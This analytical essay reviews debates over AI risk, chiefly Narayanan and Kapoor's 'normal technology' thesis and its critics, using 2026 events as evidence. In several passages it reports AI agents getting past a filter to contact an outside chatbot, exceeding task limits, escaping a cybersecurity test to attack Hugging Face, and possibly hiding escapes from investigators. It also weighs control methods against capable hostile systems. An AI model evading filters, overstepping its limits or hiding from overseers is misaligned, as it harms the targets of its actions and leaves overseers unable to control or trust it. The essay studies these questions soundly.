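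Many people repeat the warnings without profiting from them. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several who had already resigned from AI companies over safety, including Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Noahpinion also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers like to think their field is important, so they aren't entirely disinterested, but few of them stood to gain from Anthropic's listing.

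Even Gary Marcus, who had sided against Patel two weeks earlier, took Coxon seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found the account of how people think inside the laboratories plausible. The article also criticises left-leaning sceptics who reflexively answered that the companies were just trying to scare people.

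Several of the industry's critics no longer claim that it is insincere. Karpf believes in Amodei's conscience. Prospect says the technology giants "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport wonders whether OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing influenced its behaviour, but conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that futurist beliefs explain more of the companies' recklessness.

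AI companies' actions also bear on this question. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it announced a wider pause, after an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, took this as a sign that the largest AI companies were admitting they might have a problem. Employees of the AI companies also published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his essay.

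A sceptic could say that withholding a product is the best advertisement of all. OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model in February 2019, citing the danger of misuse, and released it nine months later. In 2026 it also had state attorneys general asking it to preserve documents, which is a reason for caution even in a company that fears nothing but lawsuits. The usual rule for updating on evidence shows how much weight such acts deserve:

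odds after = odds before × P(act if the danger is real) / P(act if it isn't)

If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Such a warning should be ignored rather than treated as evidence of safety. Exposing a speaker's interest removes their testimony from consideration but doesn't affect the other evidence.

An act that costs money is stronger evidence. To take invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model often ignores its limits. Suppose also that its maker would shelve such a model half the time, but would shelve a well-behaved one only a tenth of the time, for publicity or some other reason. Shelving the model then multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. It is evidence that the model breaks its limits, and much weaker evidence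 about the chance of extinction.

People can also be sincere and still act inconsistently. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but Karpf observes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, neither of whom runs an AI company, argued about motives in an exchange of open letters in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which relayed a report by The Decoder, Pinker declined in the magazine *Quillette* and dismissed such debates as a spectator sport. He thought doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering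 backed by independent oversight.

Pinker had been harsher in an earlier passage, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people who worry about AI of sharing members with the rationalist and effective altruist movements, along with a "bad epistemic habit" of stacking one dubious assumption on another. The charge about stacking assumptions criticizes their reasoning, but the remark about membership invites readers to judge the argument by its supporters' associations.

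Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but his better arguments concern whether Pinker was right. Pinker had objected, much as Kelly did, that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Alexander answered that models which improve at one task generally improve at the rest, and cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark. He added that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that models would get much better, and that each new generation had proved him wrong. He also recalled a spoof paper "proving" that machines could never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

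This deals well with the objection about measuring intelligence. It does less to answer Pinker's point about domination, since a system can be very capable without wanting power. Pinker's and Alexander's motives don't affect either argument.

Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He also found it ironic that many of the people who drove the race came from the group that had been warning about it. That criticism is more serious than a charge of insincerity, and some of the evidence for it comes from a private email. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email became public only because Musk later sued OpenAI, which he and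 Altman helped found at the end of 2015. Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote it.

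## Is AI better described as a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, call AI a "normal technology". They reject the idea that AI will decide its own future, as well as the fatalism of Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he treated the arrival of AI as something nobody could prevent. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they complain that utopians and doomsayers alike treat AI as if it were "a separate species". They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and in ways that people could influence. As a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), which discussed whether AI is an "alien mind", Narayanan argued that it is something more normal.

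Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a normal technology. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and recommend that people keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. AI might be a tool today but something else in ten years, and people might fail to control it even if it remains a tool.

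### From a new method to a changed economy

Much of the essay is about time. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: inventing an AI method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work and law around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure and causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
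|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

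Success at one stage of a technology's development and adoption is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned them around production lines.

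The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an assisted hour about 25% more productive:

share of hours × gain per assisted hour = gain in productivity

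0.5% × 25% = 0.125%

3.5% × 25% ≈ 0.875%

A better model directly improves only the gain per hour of use. If that gain doubled and people kept using AI for 3.5% of their hours, productivity would rise by 1.75%. A better model may also attract more use, but people still have to find out what it is good for.

### Keeping capable systems from becoming powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion, so they use "capability" for what a system can do and "power" for the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

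Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They see the danger as capable systems gaining power and people then losing control of them. Risk-focused researchers doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, or methods of giving a system aims that are safe even if it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from becoming powerful.

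"AI as Normal Technology" takes most of its methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt it when it passes a set limit, and auditors and monitoring software look for problems. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, because that person would either slow everything down or start approving automatically. It also doubts that alignment can prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster, and nothing in the request shows the model which, so the recipient's email filter is a better defence.

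They argue that companies will adopt such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulators can deal with companies that don't. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that neither the market nor regulators corrected social media companies in time, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

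For catastrophic risks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks. This includes protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping people who defend computer systems use AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who may build or obtain powerful AI. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments could partly control the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, and think that rivals, especially governments, can match the best models within months. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also mean that one flaw could expose everyone who relied on the same model.

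Resilience and restriction can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing model weights openly so that more people can study AI and defend themselves with it, but they concede that this would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They would change course if AI developed differently from how they expect. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed its mind could restrict only later models.

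### Who disagrees with the word "normal"?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up misunderstandings caused by their title. They hadn't meant that AI was mundane or that anyone could predict its effects. Chatbots had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and, in some cases, feeding people's delusions. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

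Narayanan and Kapoor denied being sceptics about AI and described themselves as enthusiastic early adopters. This separates them from Bender, who doubts that "artificial intelligence" names anything coherent. They expect AI to transform most jobs, but they object to assuming from the start that it will be an independent actor. In a footnote to their essay, they leave open whether a person might find it helpful to think of a particular system as an intern or a colleague. They are asking how to describe AI's effect on society, and how a person thinks of a particular system doesn't settle that.

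Some critics of the industry dislike "normal" as much as they dislike "alien". In a November talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) reminded her audience that the pair's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*. The change of title matters to anyone who hopes to keep AI out of schools, because people refuse snake oil but usually learn to live with a normal technology.

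An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects machines that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. This is a fair complaint about the title *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that electricity was also extraordinary and that they mean AI is normal in how it spreads, but a reader who sees only the title won't know that.

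### The case that AI is abnormal

In the same month as the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems find better ways to build AI and the improved systems repeat the process faster. The group expected this to begin within 2 to 10 years and to make any current estimate of what AI can't do irrelevant.

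The September guide answers that recursive self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. A better-designed model would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. AI Futures had already argued that a superintelligent system could help remove such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The dispute therefore depends on how much a system's ability helps it get its way with people and institutions, which neither side has measured.

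They also disagree about what is happening now. AI Futures thinks that cautious institutions matter less than impatient individuals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. How much the profession seems to have changed depends on what a survey counts as use. The guide adds that, nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

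Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AI Futures points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay may only show that present AI needs too much data. That is a good reply about learning, but a company with a perfect artificial driver would still have to satisfy regulators and passengers.

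The 2026 LessWrong post *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, and that their advice about resilience may be sound. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and tells us little about the technology itself. Earlier technologies helped people to think or act, while AI can do some of the thinking itself. So AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still be a different kind of thing.

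The post's best argument is its history of chess. Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, then argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat any computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think that few important tasks resemble it, since speed and heavy calculation matter less elsewhere. The post's counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins far more accurately than anyone could before. AlphaFold shows that people can be far below the limit of what is possible in a task. But biologists use it as a tool, so it doesn't show that people working with AI do worse than AI alone.

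The same author warns that future AI may have "strange and alien motivations", and gives the example of a system that starts a coffee business because somebody asked for a coffee. But wanting to supply coffee isn't alien. The example is worrying more because nothing limits what the system will do to supply it than because the aim is inhuman.

### Spies, asteroids and a pandemic

The two camps differ most over safety. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. AI Futures accepts that controls are useful while systems are roughly as capable as people, but compares relying on them later to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In this analogy, alignment corresponds to an agency making sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The analogy explains why ordinary security would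 fail against a very capable system with hostile aims, but it isn't evidence that developers will build one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. They also reject calculations that multiply a catastrophe's harm by its estimated probability, because forecasters' estimates can differ tenfold, which changes the result tenfold.

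AI Futures replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well, yet governments prepare for it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. AI Futures also points to early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. AI Futures has the stronger argument here, because uncertainty is a poor reason to act as if a danger were zero. But that doesn't make every precaution worthwhile, and Narayanan and Kapoor do support measures, such as early warning systems, that would help whichever side is right.

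Narayanan and Kapoor thought Alexander's reply mostly talked past them, so they didn't answer it point by point. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announced that the two groups were preparing a joint statement, which the magazine *Asterisk* published later in 2025. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", a system with very general and advanced abilities, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. This narrows the dispute considerably, because both sides would use ordinary technology as a guide to present-day AI and differ about how long it will remain a good one.

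### The evidence of 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was changing work slowly. By his account, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job. They are also a weak test of *AI 2027*, which is mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A laboratory could automate its own research long before this affected the unemployment rate.

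AI's abilities have grown faster than those statistics suggest. Google announced in May that a team of its agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code or checked how much of it the agents had copied. Still, they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. They typically question companies' claims in this way without denying that agents are improving.

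They are more doubtful about AI doing AI research, the capability that matters most to AI Futures. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) took recursive self-improvement seriously and said that his framework holds "unless and until" something like it causes a sudden break. In August he and Kapoor published early evidence that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence came from two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering needed to investigate questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a limit, and Amodei wrote a month later that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Both can be true, because an assistant that does the engineering can speed up a laboratory long before it can choose good questions or draw sound conclusions.

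July's attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the essay. As of September, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, included none about the attack, so readers must infer a reply from their other writing. They maintain that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They could answer that giving an agent access to a network is a kind of deployment. If so, much of what happens inside a laboratory needs the scrutiny they would apply to products.

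Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, defends the ordinary explanation in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack, and thinks talk of autonomous models conveniently excuses the company. OpenAI's failure to act on its early warnings supports much of her criticism. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that useful controls exist, but undermines their confidence that companies will use them. In their own theory, organisations take years to adapt to a new technology, and learning to control it safely is part of adapting. If agents improve every few months while safety habits spread as slowly as electricity spread through factories, the gap will be dangerous even if every necessary method is already known.

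### Did restricting AI help or hurt?

The attack is better evidence for their warning about restrictions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' hacking abilities. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to develop open security tools, though the alliance is mostly a lobbying effort in Platformer's view.

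*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, concludes that all attempts to control AI are futile, including export controls, off switches and a pause in research. That goes too far, because other countries' models couldn't have stopped regulators from making OpenAI run its own test more safely.

The attack also raises doubts about relying on AI for defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, argues that people had expected to counter rogue AI with other AI, but that the idea "came up short" in its first real test. The test wasn't fair, because the defenders lacked some of the best tools, but real defenders may often lack them too. A company developing a new model can attack with it, even by accident, before anyone else can use it for defence.

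In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had set out three signs that a government intervention is "extraordinary" and needs special justification. Such an intervention responds to harm that hasn't yet happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They were thinking mainly of rules that would stop companies from selling tools because criminals might misuse them. In July, OpenAI itself ran the agents that harmed another company, and no criminal user was involved. If a legislature now passed a law on how companies test dangerous agents, the law would show none of the three signs, so their criteria allow strict rules on laboratories.

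### What can "normal" hide?

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The comparison with electricity is useful for explaining how factories and offices change, but it does little to explain why a model learned to keep one of its developer's rules and break another. A safety inspector who relied on the comparison might not think to test for this behavior.

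Calling AI "normal" can also make a concentration of power sound routine. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. Narayanan tells people in one of his slides to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence, and the two treat concentrated power in their essay as a bigger problem than AI accidents. But they leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. AI Futures counts the armed forces among the three most important users, and noted in 2025 that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. An argument that people will remain in control is incomplete if it leaves out the armed forces, which might use AI to control other people.

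Calling AI a normal technology also has a good effect, because people expect a normal technology to have a manufacturer, an inspector and somebody they can sue. Readers who think of AI as an alien arrival may not expect any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the organisations that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They point out that American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants became safer after regulation made companies bear the cost of their carelessness.

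### What would count against each description?

Narayanan and Kapoor's restated thesis is hard to test. They call it a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological", and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. That is reasonable for a general way of thinking about technology, but if no new model can count as evidence against the thesis, then the thesis gives little reassurance about new models.

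Their essay takes more risk by predicting that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong post says both predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public, were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and might match them by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead over expert teams would. On persuasion, the post cites evidence including a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most of its debates with people. Losing a debate does people almost no harm, so the study doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to act against their interests. Experiments in which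 people give away money are a closer test, although the essay discounts small donations because people often make them willingly.

A large jump in productivity within a year or two of a new model's release would also count against them. So would a system that kept its access to computers and money while its owners tried to revoke it. OpenAI was slow to act in July, but its staff could still shut the agents down.

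AI Futures should lose confidence if AI systems are doing most AI research by 2035 and progress has hardly accelerated. If the number of escapes fell as agents became more capable, that would count against its pessimism about control, provided investigators had checked that the agents weren't just hiding better. "Alien" would become a poor description of models' values if developers could reliably predict from a model's training which rules it would follow in an unfamiliar situation.

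Some of this evidence could arrive too late to be useful. If Narayanan's framework holds only until a sudden break, governments will want to know about the break in advance. In 2025 he and Kapoor planned to turn their system for testing agents into an early warning of when AI becomes capable enough to transform a field. Such a warning will help only if somebody has already decided how to respond.
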